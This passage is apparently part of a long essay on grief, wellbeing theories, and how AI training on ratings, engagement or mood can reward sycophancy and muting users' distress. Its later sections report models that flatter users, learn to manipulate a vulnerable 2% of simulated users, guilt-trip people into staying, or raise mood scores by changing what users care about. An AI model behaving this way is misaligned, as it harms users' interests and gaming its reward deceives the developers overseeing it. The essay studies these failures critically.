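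Nozick asked whether life in the experience machine would be the best possible life, and set aside people whose alternative was something like torture. He also allowed that the machine's pleasures might be acceptable in small doses. So someone could agree with Nozick and still think that a person in agony should take any available relief.

Researchers have since asked people what they would choose. The results below come from Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) and *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), and from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

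| Choice | Share who chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter the machine, as Nozick described it in 1974 (79 students) | 16% |
| Stay in a machine one is already in, when real life is in a maximum-security prison (24 students) | 88% |
| Stay in a machine one is already in, when real life is nothing like life so far | 59% |
| Let a stranger enter who has already spent half their time in the machine | 55% |
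| Enter the machine (140 US adults online) | 42% |
| Enter the machine when all one's family and friends have entered their own (101 US adults online) | 68% |
| Take a pill that gives pleasure without changing how one perceives the world | 53% |

Many people seem to prefer whichever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In an experiment by Felipe De Brigard, 88% of people said they would stay in the machine when their real life was in prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this result as evidence of the bias without mentioning the prison, which people have good reasons to avoid anyway. The 59% who would stay when real life was merely different are better evidence. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also suggests that aversion to risk affects people's answers.

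Weijers estimated the effect of status quo bias by changing one feature of Nozick's story at a time. Removing distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 more, and saying that the stranger had already spent half their time in the machine added another 12. Only the last change directly changes the status quo, though people may also be less attached to the status quo in a stranger's life. So the bias may explain 12 to 24 points of the 40-point difference.

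People may also care more about one another than about reality itself. In the 2018 survey, the share choosing the machine rose by 26 points when everyone they loved had already entered one. The widower has one less reason to refuse, because the person he would most want to stay with is dead. People who had felt more depressed in the past week were also more willing to enter, though Weijers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

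The pill is the closest of these to the widower's treatment, which would leave him in contact with his friends and children and change only how he felt. People were about evenly split over the pill. That question was about adding pleasure to an ordinary life, so more people might accept a pill that ended grief.

A newer version of the argument avoids the problem of switching from one life to another by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in a machine. Most people seem to prefer the real one, while a hedonist has to call them equal. But anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism should choose the real life, since it feels no worse. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that reality matters, but it doesn't show how much pain the widower should bear for it.

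Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, points out that desire theorists don't clearly avoid the experience machine objection either. Some people want to enter the machine, and a simple desire theory implies that they would be right to.

### Fitting emotions and good emotions

The best argument for refusing the treatment is that the widower's grief is fitting, because it correctly represents what he has lost. Fear of a charging bear is fitting because the bear is dangerous, and envy of a rival is fitting when the rival has something good that one lacks. A fitting emotion must also be about as strong as its object warrants, so a month of despair over a lost umbrella would not be fitting.

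The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it is good or right to feel it. A review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke that may be funny, which makes amusement fitting, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson call it a "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

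The widower could make the reverse mistake of assuming that he ought to grieve because grief fits. Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, gives the example of a soldier going into mortal combat. Panic may fit the danger, but the soldier would still be rational to take a pill that blocked it and made fighting easier. Showing that the widower has reason to keep his grief therefore requires explaining what is good about having a fitting emotion.

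### What a quick recovery might cost

In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) argues that people who recover quickly from a death have something to regret. His argument starts from findings like Bonanno's on resilience. The study of 421 spouses makes those findings less certain, because most of the spouses were not resilient in negative affect. But Moller's argument applies to anyone who does recover quickly.

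Moller accepts that people who recover quickly from a spouse's death can have cared about them, since someone who would have risked their life for their spouse plainly did. But a quick recovery makes Moller question how important the spouse was to them. A baseball team that plays just as well after losing a player did not need that player much. Similarly, if a widower is soon as happy as before, perhaps he did not need his wife as much as she thought.

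This seems to apply to natural recovery but not to the treatment. If the widower would have grieved for two years without the treatment, his wife mattered to him as much as those two years would have shown. Shortening his grief with treatment doesn't show that she mattered less, just as taking a painkiller for a broken leg doesn't show that the injury was minor.

Moller's other worry, that a person who knows about a loss but feels nothing may not have fully taken it in, does apply to the treatment. We seem to grasp the value of things partly through our emotions. As evidence, Moller cites patients with emotional disorders who often fail at games of chance because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad. On this view, the treated widower would know that he had lost the person he loved most without fully grasping what the loss meant for him.

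To show that this would be a real loss, Moller imagines people called the Super-resilient. They love their spouses and would risk their lives for them, but if a spouse suddenly dies in front of them, they shrug and check what is on television. Most people find this troubling, which suggests that they don't judge grief only by how it feels. The treatment would make the widower similar to the Super-resilient, except that he would grieve for a month first.

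Moller also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after 50 years as after half an hour. They look down on us as shallow, just as the Super-resilient pity us for grieving at all. Each group approves of its own level of grief, which should make us suspicious when we approve of ours. If people naturally grieved for a week, few would take a drug to grieve for six months, even if it gave them more insight. Part of our reluctance to shorten grief may therefore be another case of status quo bias. Moller accepts that quick recovery may be best overall, and argues only that it has a drawback.

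In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, the philosopher Aaron Smuts argues that the prospect of no longer caring about the person who died should dismay us more than no longer seeing how much they mattered. The widower could therefore ask the doctor whether he would still care about his wife after treatment. If he would still want to visit her grave and finish the garden she had planned, the treatment would preserve what Smuts wants to protect. But if he would let the garden go because he no longer saw the point, he would have lost some of his care for her along with his pain.

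Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Grief and Recovery*, reply to arguments that quick recovery diminishes the earlier relationship or fails the person who died. They hold that people who no longer grieve can stand in solidarity with the dead in other ways. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, doubts this and asks why anyone should grieve at all if the other ways are just as good. The widower could answer that he can't help grieving at first, and that nobody has shown he owes his wife pain as well as loyalty.

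### Why grief fades when the loss does not

Marušić's own puzzle is about how grief fades over time. His mother died suddenly at 55, and within a few weeks he was living much as he had before. He had grieved because she was dead, and that hadn't changed. If her death was a good reason to grieve in the first week, it seems just as good a reason ten years later, but he doesn't think he was wrong to stop.

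Marušić argues that the need to get on with life is the wrong kind of reason to stop grieving. It shows that stopping would be good for him, but not that there is less to grieve about. Similarly, a belief might make someone miserable without being any less true. Marušić concludes that people have a kind of double vision. They can attend to the loss or see themselves as healing, but they can't combine the two into one view.

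This explains why the doctor's offer might offend the widower even if it would be good for him. His grief is about his wife, and "You will feel better in a week" addresses only how he feels. An AI that raised the subject should not suggest that his loss is smaller than he thinks, because that would be false as well as hurtful.

Other philosophers think that grief can stop being fitting once a person has grieved enough. Oded Na'aman argues that having felt some emotions for long enough can make it fitting to feel them less. On that view, the treatment might be a mistake because it would skip part of the grieving. Moller objects with the example of a parent who was overjoyed at a child's birth, got used to it, and is now miserable over a rejected article. The parent looks at the baby and is overjoyed again. Surely this joy is fitting, even though the parent has felt it before, because the child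 is still wonderful.

Moller argues that grief fades for practical reasons, because emotions have to reset so that they can respond to new events, and that the loss still merits grief afterward. If Moller is right, no natural length of grief is fitting, and a widower who recovers in three months has stopped grieving too early by the standard of fit, just like one who recovers in a week. Moller accepts that people may set this standard aside for practical reasons, and may even go to therapy for a fitting emotion.

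By contrast, Michael Cholbi takes the object of grief to be the griever's relationship with the person who died, as Marušić notes. A death forces that relationship to change, so grief can reasonably fade as the griever works out what the relationship has become. In *Grief: A Philosophical Guide* (2022), Cholbi argues that grieving is valuable because it gives people self-knowledge. The widower might learn how much his plans, habits and sense of self depended on his wife, and decide which of them to keep.

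Cholbi's argument may be the best positive case for grief, because it identifies something a person could want and might lose. But it makes grief valuable mainly as a means of learning, and in our case the widower can learn as much without it. In real life, he might also learn much of it by talking to his children or rereading old letters, perhaps more easily when he can think clearly. If he has thought about little else for a year and learned nothing new since the first month, the argument gives him little reason to keep grieving.

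### Whether a fitting pain is still bad

Even if the widower's grief fits his loss perfectly, a critic can still say that it is bad for him. Whether his emotion is correct is a separate question from whether his life is going well for him, and a correct response to a terrible event can be very painful. People who comfort a mourner usually want the pain to ease, even though they don't think the mourner has made a mistake.

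The fact that an emotion is fitting also means, at most, that a person may reasonably feel it. Marušić agrees with a reviewer who thinks it reasonable to grieve over a photograph of a stranger's dead child. Thousands of such deaths happen every day and grief would fit each one, but nobody's life would go better if they grieved every time. If the widower has a special reason to keep his grief, it must come from something besides fit, such as love for his wife or a wish to understand his loss.

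Moller would reply to the critic that a pleasant delusion is bad for a person too. But the treated widower would have no false beliefs. He might lack a vivid sense of what he had lost, and that sense could be worth something. After a month of grief, though, he has already had it, and it is hard to see why he must keep feeling it to have understood his loss.

In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), Michael Brady argues that some virtues require suffering. People can't develop fortitude unless they have something to endure, and feeling pain at another person's misfortune is part of being compassionate. A husband who couldn't be hurt by his wife's death might lack part of what makes a husband loving.

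That is a better argument for being able to suffer than for any particular amount of suffering. The widower has shown that he can be hurt, and he doesn't become more loving with each month he can't get out of bed. Severe distress can also damage the virtues that milder distress builds, since someone who can barely cope has little attention left for other people. An AI should not withhold help on the grounds that suffering might improve someone's character. But if the widower chooses to bear his grief because he thinks it will make him stronger or kinder, the AI has a reason to respect his choice.

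### Giving priority to suffering

Some philosophers hold that relieving suffering matters more than adding happiness. Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that a suffering person makes a moral appeal for help, but that there is no similar appeal to make someone happier who is already doing well. An AI that accepted this view would help a grieving widower before it helped a contented man enjoy his holiday more. But it is less clear what the AI should do about mild sadness.

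On the most extreme view, only suffering counts. An AI that followed this view would try to remove all sadness, however slight, and would put relieving a moment of wistfulness before creating any amount of joy. A well-known objection, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958, is that someone who cared only about reducing suffering should be willing to destroy humanity painlessly.

A more plausible view gives extra weight to severe suffering. Suppose we rate sadness from 0 to 10, and an AI has time to bring either one person down from 9 to 7 or three people down from 3 to 1 each. If each point counts equally, the AI should help the three, since it would remove six points instead of two. But if the badness of sadness is the square of its rating, the AI should help the one person, since that would reduce the total badness by 32 instead of 24.

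| Choice | Points removed | Badness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Help one person at 9 | 2 | 9² − 7² = 32 |
| Help three people at 3 | 6 | 3 × (3² − 1²) = 24 |

The AI should now help the person at 9. It would take five people at 3 to outweigh that person, and on a stricter version of the view no number of them could. Other views give priority to people whose lives are going worse overall, so a lonely man with mild sadness might come before a widower who grieves more intensely but has an otherwise good life.

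Extra weight for severe suffering also affects whether fitting grief is worth having. Let v be the value, if any, of an hour of fitting grief, and s its rating. The hour is good for the widower on balance when

v > s²

If the value of fitting grief, v, is 20, grief at intensity 3 is worth having because its weighted harm is only 9, while grief at intensity 8 is not, because its weighted harm is 64. A hedonist would set v at zero. Someone who values fitting grief could reply that v should rise with the intensity, s, because a great loss deserves intense grief. But the weighted harm rises steeply, so v would have to more than triple as s goes from 5 to 9 to keep pace with it. A person can therefore think fitting sadness is valuable and still want to relieve it when it becomes severe.

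### Acting when the theories disagree

The theories agree that sadness is bad for a person when it is severe, lasting and uninformative, meaning that it neither helps them understand anything nor fits anything that has happened. It feels terrible, nearly everyone wants to be rid of it, and it usually makes people think their lives are going badly. It also keeps them from friendship, achievement and most other things on any plausible objective list. There could be exceptions on some theories, such as a person who truly wants to go on suffering, but they must be rare. If someone has been too depressed to eat or work for months, an AI doesn't need to choose a theory before helping them find treatment. If they are thinking of suicide, it should help them reach someone at once.

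The widower after a month is a harder case. An AI might give each theory a probability and calculate which choice does best on average, but nobody knows how to compare a unit of pleasure with a unit of understanding one's loss, so the result would mostly depend on a number the AI had made up. Suppose it gives hedonism and an objective list theory 50% each, and thinks the treatment would make him 10 units better off if hedonism is true and 6 units worse off if the list theory is. The average is a gain of 2, so he should accept. If the loss is 14 units instead, the average is a loss of 2, so he should refuse.

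An aligned AI would usually do better to defer to the grieving man's considered view, the one he holds when he is reasonably calm, knows what the treatment does, and has had time to change his mind. On desire and life satisfaction theories, his wellbeing depends largely on his own view of his life. A hedonist should also take his view seriously, because he knows better than an AI how bad the grief feels. Objective list theorists often count running one's own life among the goods, and Nozick thought that part of what people want is to choose freely. If hedonism is true, deference will sometimes leave a person in pain for no good reason, though the harm is smaller when the pain is mild.

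The AI should find out what the widower thinks before the treatment, because his approval afterwards would partly be a product of it. He would probably be glad he had accepted, but the Super-resilient and the Sub-resilient are also glad to be as they are. A statement he made before his wife died could help, though people are poor at predicting how they will feel about a loss.

Grief can also distort his view. He may refuse because he believes he deserves to suffer for missing his wife's last evening in hospital, or accept at four in the morning, when he would agree to anything. The AI could ask what he would miss if the grief stopped, and ask again on a better day. If he says he wants to remember her properly, they can discuss whether that requires pain. If he says he ought to be punished, they need to address that belief first.

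One reason to wait is that he can still take the treatment next month if he refuses it today, but he may not be able to get the grief back once it has gone. But each month of waiting means another month of pain, so the argument for delay weakens as the grief becomes more severe. If he is sad but managing, the AI could tell him that the treatment exists, answer his questions and let him decide. If he can barely function, it should recommend the treatment and explain why, but still leave the decision to him.

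## How AI training can reward muting distress

A widower may need weeks to work out whether he wants his grief to end, but developers train AI systems partly on signals they can collect within minutes, such as whether a user liked a reply. A system trained on such signals may learn to give whatever brings quick relief, even if none of its developers wanted that.

### From a rating to a habit

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Users usually judge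 a reply before seeing its consequences.

Suppose the shop owner writes late one night that sales are down again. The AI could reassure them that every shop has bad years, or it could offer frank help by pointing out that the savings will run out in March and suggesting they go through the lease together. The table gives made-up effects on the owner's wellbeing.

| Reply | Tonight | Each week for ten weeks | Total |
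|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | +2 | −1 | −8 |
| Frank help | −1 | +0.5 | +4 |

Reassurance scores 3 points higher than frank help when the score covers only that night, but frank help leaves the owner 12 points better off in the end.

Training can turn this gap into a strong habit. Developers often add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, full training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in their scores and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to give the two replies equally often, and τ is 1, this gap raises the odds of reassurance to about 20 to 1. The model would then reassure the owner in 95% of such conversations, even without intending anything by it.

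Scoring later would reverse the result. After n weeks, the owner has gained 2 − n from reassurance and −1 + 0.5n from frank help. The two are equal after two weeks, so frank help would score higher in a survey in the third week.

Developers can also combine the two signals, giving weight w to the ten-week total and 1 − w to the first night. Frank help then scores higher whenever w is above 20%. It scores 0.75 points higher at 25% and 0.75 points lower at 15%, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns to do.

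The example assumes that reassurance stops the owner from dealing with the shop, but there is only weak evidence that calming people makes them less likely to act. The AI could also calm the owner, then bring up the lease. Suppose that reply gives +1 tonight and +0.5 a week, for a total of +6. It is the best of the three for the owner, but a score based on the first night would still rank it below pure reassurance.

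### Approval favours agreement

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. So training on approval doesn't always mute distress. A user who writes that their landlord has ruined their life may want the AI to agree, and may feel angrier once it does.

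The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because the changes were made at once and the assessment was early, we don't know how much of the problem came from the ratings.

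OpenAI's checks before the release also relied on users' approval, which had probably helped to cause the fault. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

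The withdrawal restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. OpenAI had meant to retire it in August 2025, but many users objected.

An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, including some in therapy-like conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate users for better feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce this behavior, but it doesn't show that any company's product behaves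 this way. If deployed models did learn the same pattern, a tester who read 50 random conversations might see manipulation in only one.

The best evidence on how agreement affects people comes from experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make peace (also reported in Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, *Affective AI Safety*, 2026). Yet they trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained the AI on their ratings would have made it more sycophantic.

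Suppose the shop owner shouted at their spouse over the accounts and feels bad about it. If an AI replies that anyone would have shouted, the owner may feel better and never apologise. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the different AIs at random, so their result is stronger evidence than the correlations between calm and inaction among Clinton voters. But the sycophantic AI also changed people's beliefs about who was at fault, so the experiments don't show that relief alone makes people less willing to apologise. An AI could comfort the owner and still say that the spouse had a point.

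Sycophancy appears to be common. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis in which language models affirmed users about 50% more often than people did. They also cite a study of more than 391,000 messages in which over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. That study covered users who had been harmed, so its figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

### Engagement can keep distress going

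A company can also train a system to increase engagement, such as how long people talk to it or how often they come back. Suppose frank help leads the owner to renegotiate the lease within a month, after four conversations. If the system offers reassurance instead, the problem remains and the owner comes back every week for ten weeks. Training for engagement would reward reassurance more, because it led to ten conversations rather than four, and the difference grows if the company measures engagement for longer.

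Social media companies have already run into this problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how early recommendation systems were built to maximise clicks, views and likes. Platforms later tried to optimise for long-term value, but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the service, so someone who couldn't stop scrolling counted as a success.

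Unlike approval, engagement is also something a system can raise by making people feel worse. A 2023 Amnesty International study, described by Ifländer and colleagues, found that TikTok showed a disproportionate amount of distressing content to users who had expressed an interest in mental health. A chatbot would be doing the equivalent if it ended each conversation with the shop owner by hinting at another problem in the accounts.

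Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how six popular companion apps, which offer users an ongoing relationship with an AI character, replied when users said goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the team's experiments, such replies made people stay much longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so companies can build a companion without them.

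Those results don't show that engagement training produced the tactics. They might have come from human conversations in the apps' training data, or a designer might have written them in. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists all three among the possible causes of harmful behaviour, and presents the links as hypotheses for others to test. It also notes that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

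Knox and colleagues also describe users of the companion app Replika who felt guilty and ashamed at the thought of abandoning their companion. Some companions reportedly made this worse by saying they were hurt or afraid when users wanted to leave. A lonely person could start using such an app to feel better and end up with a new source of distress.

The same paper suggests borrowing an idea from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and left. Developers could build a similar happy ending into an AI companion, but a company that trains for engagement has little reason to do so.

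Not every return visit is a bad sign. The owner might come back each Friday because the AI is good at cash-flow forecasts, but the engagement data would look the same if the owner came back each week for the same reassurance.

### Mood scores can reward indifference

Training an AI to improve people's mood might seem kinder. Suppose an app asks users each evening to rate their mood out of ten, and rewards its AI for replies that raise the ratings over the following month. Flattery that wears off by morning and hints designed to keep users worried would then score badly.

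But the app could raise the score without helping the owner. It could steer every conversation away from the shop, or blunt the owner's low mood with constant distraction. It might also make low ratings seem unwelcome, so the owner reports a six on a day that felt like a three.

A system that learns from mood could also change what the owner cares about. Let x be how well the shop is doing, a how much the owner cares about it, and y how they feel about everything else. A simple model of their mood is

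mood = a × x + y

Suppose a is 1, x is −4 and y is 1, so the owner's mood is −3.

| What the AI does | Mood afterwards | Result judged by how much the owner cared at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −3 |
| Helps the shop improve from −4 to −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Persuades the owner to care half as much | −1 | −3 |

The mood score rewards persuasion twice as much as practical help. By the owner's original standard, persuasion has achieved nothing.

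Ifländer and colleagues give a philosophical account of this danger, which they call affective self-alienation. A person's emotions gradually come to reflect the system's influence rather than their own history and values. Since emotions direct attention, the person may stop noticing things they used to care about, and so may never realise anything has changed. The owner might feel calm about the shop, see no reason to look at the accounts, and sincerely report that the AI has helped.

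This part of the paper is theory, and no study it cites measured such a change directly. Caring less is also not always a loss. If the shop is beyond saving, the owner may need to care less about it to take up something else, and therapists and friends often help people do this. The same drop in caring could be a recovery or a wrong done to the owner, depending on whether the owner would have agreed to it beforehand with a clear view of the facts.

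If an AI changes what a person wants, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's original preferences or their later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI for changing them. The paper also compares eight definitions of a good outcome, including ones based on original or later preferences. Each definition either left room for influence the person would not want or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

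The AI and the widower's doctor face the same difficulty. If the AI went only by the shop owner's original preferences, it could never help them let go of the shop, but judging only by their later preferences would make any change a success if the owner came to approve of it.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial solution in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their longer-term goals. They contrast this with a system that sets those goals for people. As with the accountant meeting triggered by two bad quarters, the owner could make a plan while calm and have the AI hold them to it. This works only for problems the owner foresees.

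### Whether later feedback would help

Denton and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is "alignment myopia", their term for relying on immediate satisfaction and missing how people change over months of use. They apply this to thinking, relationships and identity as well as to emotion. Users' ratings immediately reflect comfort, but not any loss of the ability to cope without the AI. Someone who gets used to a listener that is never tired or disappointed may also find other people harder to bear.

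They extend the argument from care workers to whole societies. People have often responded to a crisis with shared grief or outrage, which has sometimes pushed them to act together. If each person takes their distress to a private AI instead, that pressure may weaken.

*Alignment Myopia* is a review and an argument, with no new data. Some of the work it cites, such as Cheng's, is experimental, but the paper's claims about society are largely conjecture. Denton and colleagues also report benefits, including less loneliness among companion users who already have some friends, and they don't treat training as the only cause of the harms. Their case that current signals can't detect slow harm is stronger than their case that slow harm is widespread. Trials that follow users for weeks are the way to settle whether it is widespread.

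Better signals will be hard to build. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and panels are difficult to run at scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to a particular model behaviour. Ifländer and colleagues add that human raters judge single replies, so they can't see effects that build up over many conversations. They also argue that users' own reports are not enough, because people don't always recognise the effects on themselves.

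These difficulties matter more for training a model than for testing it. Training by the method described above needs a score for each reply, and nobody can tell how a single reply affected a person's wellbeing over a year. To test a model, a company only has to give two versions to two random groups and compare the groups later. It would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in wellbeing. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so the company could easily have found enough people, even if most of them ignored the follow-up survey. It would have had to delay the release by some weeks, which may be the main obstacle.

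A follow-up survey wouldn't detect a change that users can't see in themselves. To look for such a change, a company could ask users at the start what they hope will be different in three months, then show them their answers when the three months are up. The owner who wrote "decide about the lease" might then notice that they had stopped thinking about it.

### What developers ask of their models

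After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would hold back a model over problems with its behaviour, even if users liked it. In October 2025 it reported a further update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards and describes new tests for emotional reliance on the AI. These tests usefully check whether replies match what OpenAI wants, but they don't measure how users fare afterwards.

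OpenAI sets out what it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. In a version from October 2025, it told models to support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as attending to the circumstances of those affected.

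For the shop owner at midnight, these values could favour different replies. Agency is a reason to show them the figures. Care might be a reason to let them sleep first, and if they have asked only for comfort, faithfulness to their intent may be a reason to give it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. An adult who is sad about a real problem but in no danger is one of those hard cases.

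Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattering people or making them depend on it against their interests. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources.

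Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. This standard comes close to what an owner might want from an aligned AI, and it rules out the crudest uses of engagement. But they also want people to "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off". Frank help can lower an owner's mood that evening. The owner might still leave feeling better off if they can see that the bad news was worth hearing, or they might just feel worse. If a developer asked people at the end of each conversation whether they felt better off, and used their answers in training, the training would again reward reassurance.

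Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules here. Askell and colleagues warn that if Claude learned to always recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The worry is sensible, since a man who misses his late wife on their anniversary probably doesn't need a referral. But they admit that judgement is less predictable than a rule and harder to evaluate. An outsider can easily check whether a model recommended a therapist, but not whether it gave the right amount of comfort.

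Businesses that build products on Claude can also limit what it does. For example, Askell and colleagues think Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if a user asks. A parcel company has good reason to want this. But if the care worker's employer gave its staff assistant the same instruction, she would have to look elsewhere for help with her distress about the rota.

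### What the law requires

New York and California both have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

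California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early draft would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

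Ifländer and colleagues consider such laws deep but narrow, because they cover companions and leave out most other systems that affect people's emotions. They also doubt that reminders do much, since being told a fact seldom changes an attachment. Someone can know that a chatbot is software and still feel guilty about leaving it. China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in 2026, go further by requiring providers to set emotional boundaries, prevent overdependence, and keep their services from replacing social contact. The European Union's AI Act mentions emotion mainly to restrict systems that infer it from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice.

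The two state laws focus on emergencies and deception, where the case for a legal duty is strongest. They would not protect the shop owner, who is an adult, is not suicidal and knows that the chatbot is an AI. A companion app could comply with both laws while telling the owner every night, until the money ran out, that the shop would be fine.

Legislators have good reason not to decide how sad a shopkeeper should be or how long a widower should grieve, but they could regulate the training signal without doing so. For example, they could require any company that trains a system on users' ratings, visits or moods to check on a random sample of those users some months later and publish what it finds.

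## What trials of AI comfort and companionship found

Researchers have started to study how a comforting AI affects people over time, which ratings collected within minutes can't show. They assign people to different AI systems, or to none, and follow them for weeks. Many of these trials concern loneliness, which is a good test because psychologists have a fairly clear idea of what it is for, and so of what might go wrong if an AI took it away.

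### Loneliness as a signal to seek company

The neuroscientist John Cacioppo described loneliness as a biological signal, like hunger or pain. *Away from the herd* explains that loneliness gets people to repair their ties with others, just as hunger gets them to eat. A student who has just moved to a new city and eats alone every night may feel lonely enough to knock on a neighbour's door.

Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, argues that AI companions may suppress loneliness that people need to feel. Bloom, a psychologist, thinks loneliness leads people to contact a friend and to ask what they might be doing to drive others away. A teenager whose AI companion finds every monologue fascinating may never learn to notice when a listener is bored. Bloom also co-wrote a paper in praise of empathic AI, and makes an exception for some elderly or cognitively impaired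 people. Their loneliness, Bloom writes, is "a signal that can't be acted on", so comforting them is humane.

Cacioppo's theory also gives a reason to doubt that loneliness always helps people who could act on it. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* explains that, under this theory, loneliness can make people withdraw from others to protect themselves. *All the Lonely People* describes how this becomes a cycle. Lonely people who manage to reconnect feel better, but those who fail for long enough start to watch for signs of rejection, expect the worst and become defensive, which leaves them more alone. So loneliness might help the student in the third week of term, but if it lasts for two years, it might keep the same student indoors.

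If Bloom is right, an AI companion will relieve loneliness at once, but people will then make less effort with others and after some months will be no less lonely than before. For people whose loneliness has already made them withdraw, relief should instead make it easier to see others. Most trials have tested only for the immediate relief.

### Relief within minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation among the 54 people who chatted with the companion, and by about the same among the 46 who chatted with a person. It did not clearly change among people who used YouTube, and it rose slightly among those who did nothing. People felt less lonely after talking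 to the companion than they had expected.

About half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when De Freitas and colleagues included them. So the immediate relief is probably real. In another of their experiments, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt relief each time, but the relief did not build up. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, calls it acute rather than durable. A 15-minute chat with a stranger has a similar immediate effect, but the stranger might become a friend.

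### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on AI companionship over time, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Its two trials included 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

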